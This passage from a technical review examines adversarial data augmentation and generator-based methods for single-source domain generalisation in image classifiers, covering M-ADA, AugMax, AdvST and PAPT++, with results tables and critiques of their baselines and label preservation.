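Volpi and colleagues print $1/\gamma$ where this formula has $1/(2\gamma)$, although the proof in their appendix gives the latter. The slip does not affect training, which never uses the formula.

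A closer approximation includes the curvature of the loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives $H$. The best move is then $d = (\gamma I - H)^{-1}v$, which is a *regularised Newton step* in feature space. Newton's method moves to the peak of a quadratic approximation, and the added $\gamma I$ keeps the step short and stable. Gradient ascent approximates this step without inverting a large matrix.

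For a classifier, the slope is $v = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_y$, where $w_j$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $j$, $p_j$ is the predicted probability of that class, and $y$ is the correct class. Training on the perturbed copies therefore roughly penalises the squared distance between the correct class's weight vector and the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The size of this penalty depends on the example, whereas ridge regularisation pulls every weight towards zero whatever the data.

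Suppose a model has one feature and two classes with weights 1 and −1, where the first class is correct and $\gamma = 10$. At $z_0 = 0$ both classes have probability 0.5, and $v = -1$. The straight-line approximation gives a move of 0.1 towards the wrong class and a rise in loss of 0.05. The Newton step and the exact solution both give a move of 0.111. The exact rise is 0.056, close to the result from the formula with the factor of one half and well below the 0.1 from the printed version. If the correct class already has a probability of 0.9, the slope shrinks to −0.2 and the approximate rise to 0.002. The penalty therefore acts mainly on examples that the network gets wrong or only just gets right.

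The theorems behind both interpretations require $\gamma$ to exceed a bound on the curvature and every feature vector to be reachable. A hidden layer that ends in a ReLU breaks the second condition because its outputs are never negative. The experiments use values of $\gamma$ as small as one millionth, and a value that small almost certainly breaks the first condition. With so weak a penalty, the best perturbation is much too far away to reach in 15 ascent steps, so the number of steps probably limits the perturbation more than $\gamma$ does.

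### Digits

Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and tested it on the other four digit sets. The table shows accuracy in per cent with $\gamma = 1$.

| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 78.9 |
| 1 round | 28.4 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 77.8 |
| 2 rounds | 30.6 | 57.9 | 43.1 | 77.2 |
| 3 rounds | 31.4 | 57.1 | 42.6 | 77.4 |
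| 4 rounds | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 |

One round has very little effect. Four rounds add 3.5 to 5.2 points on the first three sets, but the network still misclassifies two thirds of the house numbers in SVHN.

On USPS, the set most like MNIST, accuracy was below the baseline in all 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and $K$ that they tried. They explain that training for the worst case never explores the region around USPS because it is so close to the source. The worst-case set does include nearby domains, but the guarantee still allows the loss on those domains to rise. The fall in accuracy may also be partly noise. All 44 results share one baseline, whose runs varied by about 1.7 points, and two later groups who repeated the comparison found small rises on USPS, from 76.94% to 77.26% and from 79.92% to 80.40%. The method seems to do nothing useful for a domain this close to the source.

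Volpi and colleagues also compared their method with ADDA, a domain adaptation algorithm. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M. It did worse on SYN even with many target images, and it did not converge on SVHN.

### Street scenes

The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated street scenes in which the network must label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The training data were 900 images from one place in one condition (dawn, fog, night, spring or winter), and the test data came from two other places in all five conditions. The score is the mean intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the total area they cover, calculated for each class and then averaged.

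For models trained on highway scenes, one round of augmentation raised the score in all 50 tests. The gain was largest after training on night scenes, where the average over ten tests rose from 13.1 to 21.8. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the standard model's strong bias towards dark scenery. The results were less uniform for models trained on scenes from a city resembling New York. After training on the city's spring images, nine of the ten scores fell, and the average dropped from 20.2 to 17.9.

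The baselines in this experiment were weak. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, repeated part of the experiment with the same type of network. For training on the highway in spring, their standard model averaged 35.0, compared with 16.0 in the original, and the gain from augmentation shrank from 7.3 points to 1.8. For dawn, the gain shrank from 6.1 points to 1.0. Much of the original improvement may therefore have made up for a poorly trained network.

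### Choosing γ without a target

Practitioners normally choose a setting such as $\gamma$ by comparing accuracy on held-out examples. Here those examples come from the source domain, so this method would favour values that suit the source rather than the unknown target.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters fairly little for digits. With two rounds, accuracy on SVHN stayed between 29.9% and 32.7% as $\gamma$ ranged from a millionth to ten thousand, and every value beat standard training. Volpi and colleagues welcome this because nobody can tune $\gamma$ properly. The result also fits the suspicion that $\gamma$ barely limits the perturbations.

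The method hedges over the value of $\gamma$ by training an ensemble of seven models, with $\gamma$ equal to 1, 0.1 and so on down to a millionth. All seven classify each test image, and the ensemble uses the prediction with the highest probability. If one model gives "3" a probability of 0.6 and another gives "8" a probability of 0.9, the answer is 8. Earlier work showed that networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so a confident model is more likely to have trained on something similar. This is a heuristic, because a network can also be confident and wrong.

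The ensemble improved accuracy on several test sets, though not on USPS. Qiao and colleagues measured its average accuracy over the four digit sets at 55.8%, compared with 54.6% for a single model, but the ensemble was seven times as large and took seven times as long to run. It is hard to apply to street scenes, where the network makes a separate prediction for every pixel.

### Pushing the copies away from the source

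Qiao and colleagues argue that the feature distance holds the fictitious domains too close to the source. Their method, M-ADA, adds a term that rewards distance in the input. They first train an autoencoder $V$, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the source data. (They use a Wasserstein autoencoder, which also keeps the compressed codes close to a chosen distribution.) It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error shows how far an image has left the source. Gradient ascent then maximises

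$$L(\theta,x,y) - \alpha\,c_\theta(x,x_0) + \beta\,\|x - V(x)\|^2$$

The last term pushes the image away from the source, while the middle term pulls its features back towards those of the original. After each round, the autoencoder is retrained on the new copy.

They also replace the ensemble with a single model, using *meta-learning*, in which each update prepares the model for the next task. To simulate moving from the source to a domain outside it, the training loop takes a trial gradient step on the source data and measures the loss of the resulting weights on every fictitious domain. It then updates the original weights to reduce both that loss and the loss on the source.

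The table gives accuracy in per cent on the same digit sets. The last row is a later extension.

| Training method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.83 | 52.72 | 39.65 | 76.94 | 49.29 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 35.51 | 60.41 | 45.32 | 77.26 | 54.62 |
| M-ADA without the push | 37.33 | 61.43 | 45.58 | 77.37 | 55.43 |
| M-ADA without the pull | 41.36 | 67.28 | 47.94 | 78.22 | 58.70 |
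| M-ADA without meta-learning | 41.45 | 67.86 | 48.76 | 76.12 | 58.55 |
| M-ADA | 42.55 | 67.94 | 48.95 | 78.53 | 59.49 |
| M-ADA with uncertainty | 43.32 | 67.38 | 57.14 | 77.39 | 61.31 |

The push accounts for most of the gain over the original method. It more than doubled the measured distance between the source and the copies, from 0.032 to 0.078, and removing it lowers the score by 4 points. Removing the feature distance lowers the score by only 0.8 points, which is surprising because that distance was central to the original argument.

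The direction of the push also matters. When Qiao and colleagues rewarded pixel distance from the original image instead of reconstruction error, the average fell to 55.71%, barely better than with no push. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the full method reached 65.59%, against 58.26% for the original augmentation and 56.15% for standard training.

M-ADA has more settings to choose. Accuracy peaked at three rounds and then fell. Qiao and colleagues attribute the drop to instability and to copies that no longer match their labels. They chose the number of rounds and $\beta$ that gave the best accuracy, apparently on the unseen digit sets. Someone with no target data could not do this, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

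In a separate experiment on the MNIST-to-SVHN task, M-ADA labelled 36.61% of the house numbers correctly without target data. After further training on seven labelled house numbers per digit, 70 images in all, it reached 56.33%. That gain of 19.72 percentage points is larger than any method in the table achieves over standard training.

*Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021) replaced the autoencoder, which takes time to train, with a small auxiliary network. This network learns the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and training adds noise from that distribution to the hidden features. The made-up domain consists of these altered features, with no corresponding images. The learned spread also controls how much the method blends the altered features with the originals and how much it softens the labels by giving a little probability to the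 other classes.

This cut the number of weights by about a quarter and training time from 23.7 to 16.4 minutes. Average accuracy on the digit sets rose by 1.8 points, but all of that gain came from SYN. Of the other three sets, one improved slightly and two got slightly worse, so the results don't clearly show that the extension moves further from the source in general.

### Adding entropy to the search

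Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, start from the same complaint, that raising the loss does not by itself produce large shifts. They add the entropy of the predicted probabilities to the quantity that gradient ascent maximises:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\,h(\theta,x) - \gamma\,c_\theta(x,x_0), \qquad h(\theta,x) = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

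Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Suppose a network classifies images of ten digits. For one image, it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.01 and a single wrong digit 0.99, so the loss is 4.61 and the entropy 0.06. For another, it gives all ten digits a probability of 0.1, so the loss and the entropy are both 2.30. With $\beta = 10$, the value Zhao and colleagues used for digits, the first image scores 5.2 before the distance penalty and the second 25.3. The search therefore favours ambiguous images over confidently misread ones. This may help keep the labels correct, because a digit that the network confidently misreads may really have become another digit.

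Zhao and colleagues derive the term from information theory. They want images that the network's internal representation retains a lot of information about, and they show that the entropy of the predicted label is a lower bound on that amount. The argument has a weakness, because it assumes that the network assigns each image exactly one label. Under that assumption the entropy for a single image is zero, but the method is supposed to increase that entropy. The experiments support the term better than this derivation does.

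In their digit tests, entropy raised accuracy over the original augmentation from 35.70% to 42.00% on SVHN, from 58.65% to 63.98% on MNIST-M and from 47.18% to 49.80% on SYN, but accuracy fell from 80.40% to 79.10% on USPS. On PACS, with AlexNet trained on three domains, average accuracy rose from 69.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over four networks, it rose from 75.1% to 80.5%, though accuracy was slightly lower than with standard training on fog, brightness and contrast. The change takes one line of code, but it works only for classification, since a network that predicts a number has no class probabilities.

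### Normalisation that adapts to each image

In *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) examine how the network itself contributes to failure on new domains. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which subtract a mean from each channel of features and divide by a standard deviation. Once the network is trained, both numbers are fixed averages from the training data. They are wrong for a new domain with different brightness or contrast, however good the augmentation was.

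Fan and colleagues give each layer a small network that takes the mean and standard deviation of the current image's features and computes the values to use for that image. They train these networks together with the rest of the model, on the source data and the perturbed copies. Each layer starts with mostly the image's raw statistics and gradually shifts to the learned ones, because training is unstable otherwise.

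On CIFAR-10-C the average accuracy over all severities was as follows, in per cent.

| Normalisation | Standard training | Adversarial data augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 73.8 | 75.7 |
| Each image's own statistics | – | 83.5 |
| Learned statistics | 82.0 | 86.0 |

Normalising with learned statistics, without any perturbed data, scores more than 6 points higher than using perturbed data with batch normalisation. Even the older technique of using each image's raw statistics gives most of the improvement. The perturbed copies add 4 points on top of the learned statistics, but normalisation contributes more.

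The size of that share is uncertain. The scores in the first row match those Qiao and colleagues had reported for a 16-layer network, but Fan and colleagues trained a 40-layer one. Zhao and colleagues measured 79.7% for the original augmentation on a narrower 40-layer network, which suggests that a fair comparison would show a smaller gain. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 95.4% to 94.6%.

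Fan and colleagues added their layers to two other methods that make training harder. The first tries random combinations of ready-made image transformations and keeps the most damaging one. Its average accuracy on the digit sets was 68.5% alone and 70.1% with the new layers. The second switches off the features that influence the prediction most. With one PACS domain for training and three for testing, adding the layers raised its accuracy from 61.8% to 68.1%, and from 41.6% to 54.6% when the training domain was photographs.

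### Adjusting the learning rate

The most recent method leaves both the perturbation and the network alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, argue that training on perturbed examples explores too few settings of the weights, because each perturbation is local. They borrow a measure from the study of chaotic systems. Imagine two training runs whose weights differ at first by a tiny amount $\delta\theta_0$ and after $t$ steps by $\delta\theta_t$. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the long-run average rate at which this difference grows:

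$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\ln\frac{\|\delta\theta_t\|}{\|\delta\theta_0\|}$$

The runs converge if the exponent is negative and drift apart if it is positive. Zhang and colleagues want to keep the exponent just below zero, where they expect training to be stable but still able to explore. Whenever their running estimate of the exponent rises by $\Delta\lambda$, they multiply the learning rate by $e^{-\beta\Delta\lambda}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the rule reacts. Otherwise they leave the rate unchanged. The learning rate therefore never rises, and the rule acts as a decay schedule that slows training as the exponent approaches zero.

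The main results build on AdvST, a method that searches over the settings of ready-made image transformations instead of changing pixels freely. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 with one source domain. DomainNet has 345 classes, and its source domain is photographs.

| Training method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.80 | 43.60 | 23.77 |
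| Adversarial data augmentation | 61.11 | 44.75 | 24.26 |
| Maximum-entropy augmentation | 60.22 | 45.35 | 24.63 |
| AdvST | 67.06 | 52.60 | 27.22 |
| AdvST with the Lyapunov rule | 69.46 | 54.38 | 28.15 |

The rule adds 0.9 to 2.4 points to AdvST on the full datasets. It helps much more when data are scarce. With a tenth of the PACS training images, it raised accuracy from 49.26% to 58.73%.

Zhang and colleagues also applied this rule to the original augmentation. On Office-Home, accuracy rose from 44.75% to 49.90%, a bigger gain than the perturbations themselves had brought. The main comparisons do not include standard training with the same rule, so part of this gain may have nothing to do with fictitious domains. On PACS, accuracy rose by 0.52 points, from 61.62% to 62.14%. Their two baseline scores for the original augmentation, 61.11% in one comparison and 61.62% in another, differ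 by about as much.

Entropy brings no clear advantage in these tests, despite its success on digits and CIFAR-10-C. Free perturbations improve on standard training by 2 to 3 points on PACS, at most 2 on Office-Home and less than 1 on DomainNet, while AdvST's transformations improve on it by 9.3, 9.0 and 3.5 points on the same three datasets. All of these methods fail on DomainNet's most distant domain, which consists of quick doodles of a few lines each. Standard training labels 3.36% of them correctly, the original augmentation 4.30%, and AdvST with the Lyapunov rule 6.70%.

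## What kinds of perturbation resemble real changes of domain?

A change of domain usually alters every picture in a similar way, such as by adding brushwork in paintings or snow in winter photographs. Adversarial training instead computes a separate perturbation for each image. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested such training on real changes of domain using DomainBed, which trains competing methods under one protocol. Adversarial training averaged 71.2% accuracy over four datasets, compared with 71.1% for standard training. It raised accuracy from 79.7% to 81.5% on PACS but lowered it from 70.7% to 68.2% on NICO, which shows objects against different backgrounds.

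On NICO, accuracy collapsed at large perturbation radii when each image had its own perturbation, but held up when all the images in a domain shared one.

### One perturbation for a whole domain

A *universal perturbation* is a single pattern of pixel changes that raises the loss on many images. To find one for a domain, the training loop averages the gradient of the loss over a batch of images and moves the pattern in that direction. Averaging largely cancels the parts of the gradient that are specific to one image and preserves the part common to all of them. In a batch of 64, independent parts shrink to about an eighth of their size.

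Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the structure of real domain shifts. Styles and backgrounds recur across a domain, and a background such as grass also repeats within a picture. A real shift therefore has few degrees of freedom, and they argue that the perturbation should too.

A simpler explanation for the results at large radii is that training against a shared pattern is an easier task. A search that treats each image separately could choose the shared pattern for every image, so its worst case is at least as bad as that of a search for a shared pattern. Training against a shared pattern might therefore work at large radii even if the pattern resembled no real shift.

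Wang and colleagues propose two training methods based on shared perturbations. One of them, LDAT, limits the *rank* of the shared pattern. A pattern of rank 1 is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so all its rows are scaled copies of each other, and a pattern of rank 10 is the sum of ten of these. For one colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels, LDAT builds the pattern as a product $\delta = AB$, where $A$ has 224 rows and 10 columns and $B$ has 10 rows and 224 columns. In a domain of 2,000 images, the search can set 4,480 values per channel, which all the images share.

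| Perturbation | Free values |
|---|---|
| Separate for each image | 100,352,000 |
| One shared pattern | 50,176 |
| One shared pattern of rank 10 | 4,480 |

MAT, the other method, learns $k$ patterns for each domain, along with weights for mixing them:

$$\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\delta_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,\quad \|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$$

Every image in the domain receives the same mixture, so the number of perturbations falls to one, not to $k$ as Wang and colleagues describe. A weighted average of patterns within the radius also lies within the radius, so MAT can produce exactly the same perturbations as a single shared pattern. Changing $k$ affects only how gradient ascent searches among them. Yet accuracy on PACS rose from 80.6% at $k=5$ to 82.3% at $k=20$, which the argument about degrees of freedom cannot explain.

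The table gives accuracy in per cent after tuning. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and the average leaves out Colored MNIST.

| Training method | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | NICO | Average | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.7 | 62.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 28.1 |
| Separate perturbations | 82.6 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 29.1 |
| MAT | 82.3 | 64.5 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
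| LDAT | 82.6 | 61.0 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 52.5 |

On average, MAT improves on standard training by 1.0 point and LDAT improves on it by 0.4. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. MAT's largest gain, 2.4 points on Office-Home, comes with a standard error of 2.1. With Colored MNIST included, MAT's average advantage grows to 8.3 points, but for that dataset Wang and colleagues chose the settings using data from the test domain, where the association between colour and label is reversed. The task also has only two labels, so LDAT's 52.5% is little better than guessing.

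The printed settings give a radius of 0.1 under the $\ell_2$ norm for every dataset except Colored MNIST. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about 0.00026, or a fifteenth of one step on the usual 256-step scale. If the code used these settings, the shared pattern was much too faint to imitate a new style or background.

Wang and colleagues also analyze a toy problem in which a linear classifier must tell cows from camels, and the background matches the label with probability $p$. They prove that a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the background rises with $p$ under standard training, but need not rise with a shared perturbation. However, a low lower bound allows low reliance but doesn't guarantee it. Their condition also fails when the perturbation is small relative to the background feature, as they assume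 it is.

On NICO, the adversarial data augmentation of Volpi and colleagues scored only 66.6%, well below standard training, although Wang and colleagues ran it with 5 ascent steps instead of 15. When they trained MAT on PACS sketches alone, it labelled 93.3% of the photographs correctly. They report no standard baseline for that test, and the result needs replication because it is far above what other methods achieve from sketches.

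### Searching over image edits

Adding a fixed pattern to every image cannot reproduce most changes of style, because a style changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the picture. For example, turning a digit into its negative replaces each pixel value $x$ with $1-x$, and no single pattern added to every digit does that. Ordinary image edits, such as changes of contrast or colour, also change pixels by amounts that depend on the picture, and they need only a few settings.

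Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, search for the most damaging chain of such edits. They use ten operations, including brightness, sharpness, conversion to grey and solarising (inverting all values above a threshold). With the available strengths, there are 211 options per step, which gives about 9.4 million chains of three steps and 418 billion chains of five. To score a chain, they apply it to every image and measure the model's accuracy. This requires no gradients, so it works even without access to the model's weights.

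They try two ways of searching:

- **Random search** tests 10,000 chains and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy.
- **Evolutionary search** starts with ten random chains, favours the most damaging ones, splices pairs of them together and changes a few steps at random. After 99 generations it has tested 1,000 chains.

Evolutionary search found more harmful chains with a tenth of the tests. Volpi and Murino use either search in training by repeatedly looking for the chain that hurts the current model most and adding it to the augmentations. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST with chains of three steps.

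| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial data augmentation | Random chains | Worst chains (random search) | Worst chains (evolutionary search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Worst chain, random search | 16.0 | 19.2 | 94.1 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Worst chain, evolutionary search | 12.2 | 17.7 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| Negatives | 43.6 | 44.8 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
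| Shifted hue and brightness | 97.9 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 97.1 |

Free perturbations in the style of adversarial data augmentation give almost no protection against these edits. Training on random chains of edits provides most of the improvement, raising accuracy on the worst chain from 12.2% to 92.7%, and searching for the worst chains during training adds about 5 more points. On images with shifted hue and brightness, the model trained with the search did slightly worse than the one trained on random chains. Most of these tests use the same edits as the training, or close relatives of them, so they show that the model has learned to ignore those edits but provide much less evidence about how it handles other changes.

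Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, leave the choice of edits to chance and search only over how to blend them. Their starting point is AugMix, an earlier method that passes an image through three random chains $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and mixes the results with the original. AugMax finds the mixture with the highest loss:

$$\max_{m,\,w}\; L\Big(\theta,\; (1-m)\,x + m\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,T_i(x),\; y\Big), \qquad 0\le m\le 1,\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

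The weights $w_i$ sum to one, so the search sets only three independent numbers per image, whereas an unrestricted perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image sets 3,072. Another term in the training loss keeps the model's predictions similar for the original and altered versions.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues support combining random changes with adversarial search by comparing the hidden features of altered images in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. AugMix, which alters images at random, spread each class over a wider region but put few images near the boundaries between classes. PGD, which searches for worst-case changes, moved images to the boundaries but bunched them together. AugMax, which combines the two approaches, produced images that were both spread out and hard to classify.

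With an added normalisation layer, AugMax beat the best earlier results by 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.71 on ImageNet-C. The layer normalises half of the feature channels using each image's own statistics, and the other half using separate batch normalisations for clean and altered images. Without it, AugMax improved only marginally on AugMix, so part of the apparent benefit of harder data depends on normalisation, as in the experiments of Fan and colleagues. Training on ImageNet takes about 1.5 times as long with AugMax as with AugMix, and about ten times as long with ordinary adversarial training.

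*AdvST* (2023) chains standard augmentations together, treats their settings as learnable parameters and searches for settings that produce difficult examples. The paper shows that this amounts to distributionally robust optimisation over the distributions that the augmentations can generate. Zhang and colleagues found that AdvST beat free perturbations, but they did not test the same augmentations with random settings, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the search. In the experiments by Volpi and Murino and in AugMax, the set of augmentations mattered more than the search for the worst case.

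### Searching inside an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model can make changes that a list of edits cannot, such as turning a dog to face the other way or moving it from a kitchen to a beach. It can produce a new picture of a given class by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, following a text prompt.

*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to enlarge a single source domain. Its method, PAPT, first learns a prompt for each class from the source images. Each prompt is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word. PAPT then learns prompts for styles, starting with three named ones (watercolour, oil painting and pixelated). Each new style is supposed to differ from all the stored ones while the picture still matches its class.

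Although the title includes the word "adversarial", this search does not use the classifier. It looks for unfamiliar styles, whether or not the classifier gets the pictures wrong. The printed loss does not measure unfamiliarity properly. It converts a picture's similarities to the stored styles into probabilities that sum to one, then minimises the sum of their logarithms. With two stored styles, a picture equally unlike both gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, for a sum of −1.39. A picture that clearly belongs to one of them might get 0.99 and 0.01, for a sum of −4.62, which counts as better even though its style is more familiar.

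Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, bring the classifier's loss into the search:

1. Tune the generator to produce varied pictures that match the prompt "a photo of a [class]", and keep 32 of them per class as references.
2. Train the classifier on the source domain, then freeze it.
3. Tune a small set of added weights $\phi$ in the generator to minimise $L_{\text{den}}(\phi) - \lambda L_{\text{risk}}(\phi)$. Here $L_{\text{risk}}$ is the classifier's average loss on generated pictures. $L_{\text{den}}$ is the generator's error when it removes noise from the reference pictures.
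4. Generate 16 pictures per class, add them to the training data and update the classifier.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for eight rounds, freezing the updated classifier each time.

The next table shows the results on PACS, with one column for each source domain. Each figure is the average accuracy in per cent on the other three domains.

| Training data | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
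|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 34.00 | 58.60 | 66.40 | 27.50 | 46.60 |
| With plain generated photographs | 40.23 | 59.17 | 68.80 | 66.91 | 58.78 |
| With learned class prompts and named styles | 55.55 | 68.87 | 71.56 | 69.36 | 66.34 |
| With one learned style added | 58.72 | 69.00 | 75.61 | 77.55 | 70.22 |
| Full PAPT | 62.12 | 69.84 | 78.57 | 80.34 | 72.72 |
| PAPT++ without the classifier's loss | 61.53 | 71.73 | 78.92 | 78.50 | 72.67 |
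| Full PAPT++ | 61.08 | 70.01 | 80.45 | 82.18 | 73.43 |

PAPT adds 26.1 points to source-only training, and 19.7 of those come before it learns any new style. In PAPT++, steering by the classifier's loss contributes 0.76 of the 26.8 points gained. This steering helps when the source domain is cartoons or sketches but lowers accuracy when it is photographs or paintings. On VLCS, steering contributes 1.96 of the 12.3 points gained, almost all from one of the four source domains.

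The steering also had little effect on the loss it was meant to raise. On PACS, the source-trained guiding classifier's average loss on the generated pictures went from 0.78 to 0.79. The loss of a separate, larger classifier rose more, from 6.05 to 6.70, so the pictures became somewhat harder. The large gains in these experiments come mostly from using a generator, whether or not it is steered.

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use generators to redefine the set of distributions itself. Their argument is that a KL set cannot include new images, while a Wasserstein set is hard to search and, in its usual approximations, includes many unrealistic distributions. They instead consider the distributions $P_\phi$ that a generator can produce as its weights $\phi$ vary, and keep those whose reconstruction loss $J$ on the source data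 stays below a limit:

$$\{P_\phi : J(\phi, P_0) \le \epsilon\}$$

The search then runs over a finite list of weights, and its results should look like the data the generator was trained on. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* describes the same aim for planning problems, where a useful stress test needs "adverse but plausible" scenarios.

### Keeping the label true

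In all these methods, the altered or generated picture keeps its intended label. This is fairly safe when the pixel radius is small, because a change that nobody notices rarely turns a picture of a dog into one of a horse. Some researchers replace pixel distance with a learned measure of visual similarity for the same reason. Larger and more realistic changes need another way to ensure that the label is still correct.

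Volpi and Murino acknowledge that nothing in their search checks whether a person would still give the edited picture the same label, so they rely on simple colour changes and short chains of edits to preserve it. Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. A dog in black and white is still a dog, but a model that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones needs the colour. A long enough chain can also wipe out the picture, and a search for the highest loss will tend to find such chains.

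A generator is more likely to change what the picture shows, because the easiest way to make a classifier fail on "dog" is to draw something else. PAPT++ guards against this with $L_{\text{den}}$, which keeps the generator good at reconstructing the reference pictures. Xu and colleagues checked the generated pictures by classifying them with CLIP.

| Pictures | CLIP agrees with the label (%) | Accuracy on PACS (%) |
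|---|---|---|
| References only | 90.3 | 67.49 |
| Without the classifier's loss | 93.1 | 72.67 |
| Without $L_{\text{den}}$ | 61.8 | 70.65 |
| Full PAPT++ | 87.5 | 73.43 |

Without the safeguard, CLIP's prediction differs from the label on more than a third of the pictures. With it, the prediction still differs on one in eight, about twice the rate for pictures generated without using the classifier's loss. Some of these pictures may be labelled correctly but hard to classify, since CLIP makes mistakes too. CLIP is also not a fully independent check, because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder for its prompts.

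The safeguard works on the generator as a whole and does not check individual pictures. Xu and colleagues prove that a low $L_{\text{den}}$ limits the KL divergence from the reference distribution $P_A$ to the generated distribution $P_\phi$. That direction of the divergence penalises a generator for leaving out reference pictures but is lenient about extra ones. Suppose half of the generated pictures follow the reference distribution and the other half show the wrong class. Then

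$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_A \,\|\, \tfrac12 P_A + \tfrac12 P_{\text{wrong}}\big) \;\le\; \ln 2 \;\approx\; 0.69$$

however absurd the wrong half is. Wen and Yang bound the divergence in the same direction. They have a good reason, because this is what allows their set to include images that the source lacks. But the same leniency admits images with false labels, so neither bound can replace an inspection of the pictures.

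Even with true labels, the pictures may not resemble the target. Xu and colleagues bound the loss in the target domain by the worst-case loss within their set plus a coverage term, which is the maximum loss times the distance from the target to the set. They measure that distance by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is 0.3 and the maximum loss is 5, the coverage term adds 1.5. If the target consists entirely of pictures that the generator never produces, the distance is 1 and the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum loss. Measuring the distance requires data from the target.

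### How unseen is the target?

Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, compare augmentation for unknown domains to a lottery, because a model does well on targets that happen to resemble its augmented data and poorly on the rest. Their method builds several surrogate domains, each made by applying one consistent group of edits (texture, colour or geometry) to all the source images. It then trains a small network to recognise the domain from a batch and adjust the features to suit it. This helps the model adapt to the kind of shift it encounters, but the designer still chooses which kinds to simulate.

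A designer who knows the usual test sets can choose perturbations that are more likely to resemble them. The digit sets, for example, differ largely in colour, contrast and background, so colour edits are a good guess. *AdvST* openly recommends selecting augmentations from partial knowledge of the target, such as a description of its style. That is sensible when such a description is available, but the target is then no longer entirely unseen. AugMix takes the opposite approach and leaves out edits that overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, an exclusion that AugMax inherits.

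Image generators bring in much more knowledge, and it is harder to notice. In the PACS results, a classifier trained only on sketches averages 27.50% accuracy on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Adding pictures generated from the prompt "a photo of a [class]", with no style search, raises that to 66.91%. Photographs are one of the three target domains, so the generator has supplied labelled examples that closely resemble a supposedly unseen domain.

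When photographs are the source, the same plain pictures add only 6 points, and PAPT++ reaches 61.08%, compared with 62.50% for the best competing method in its authors' comparison. When sketches are the source, PAPT++ reaches 82.18%, compared with 65.64% for the best method outside the PAPT family. Its advantage on PACS is therefore largest when the training data lack ordinary photographs.

PAPT's named styles may also overlap with the test domains. Its first set includes watercolour and oil painting, and one of the PACS domains is art paintings. Two other sets, one with ink drawing and the other with line art and pastel, gave almost the same average accuracy (72.13% and 72.57%, against 72.72%), so the exact words matter little. But all three sets consist mainly of artistic styles, and the generator had already learned all of them. Xu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the weight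 of the style loss by its accuracy on PACS, which lets a little more information about the targets into training.

On VLCS, where every domain consists of ordinary photographs, plain generated pictures raised accuracy from 61.95% to 68.28%. Here the generator may simply provide more varied examples of each class. A comparison with the same number of extra real photographs would show whether generation adds anything beyond more data.

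To find out whether PAPT++ helps on PACS domains that its generator has never seen, someone would have to train a generator on photographs alone and repeat the tests with it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CLIP, whose score on renditions more than doubled when its training images included sketches and paintings. Until this is done for PACS, the results mainly concern domains that the generator has probably seen, even though the classifier has not. That is enough for someone building a classifier that will face sketches or paintings, since public generators can draw both, but it is little help to a hospital about to install a new type of scanner if the generator's training data included no scans from it.

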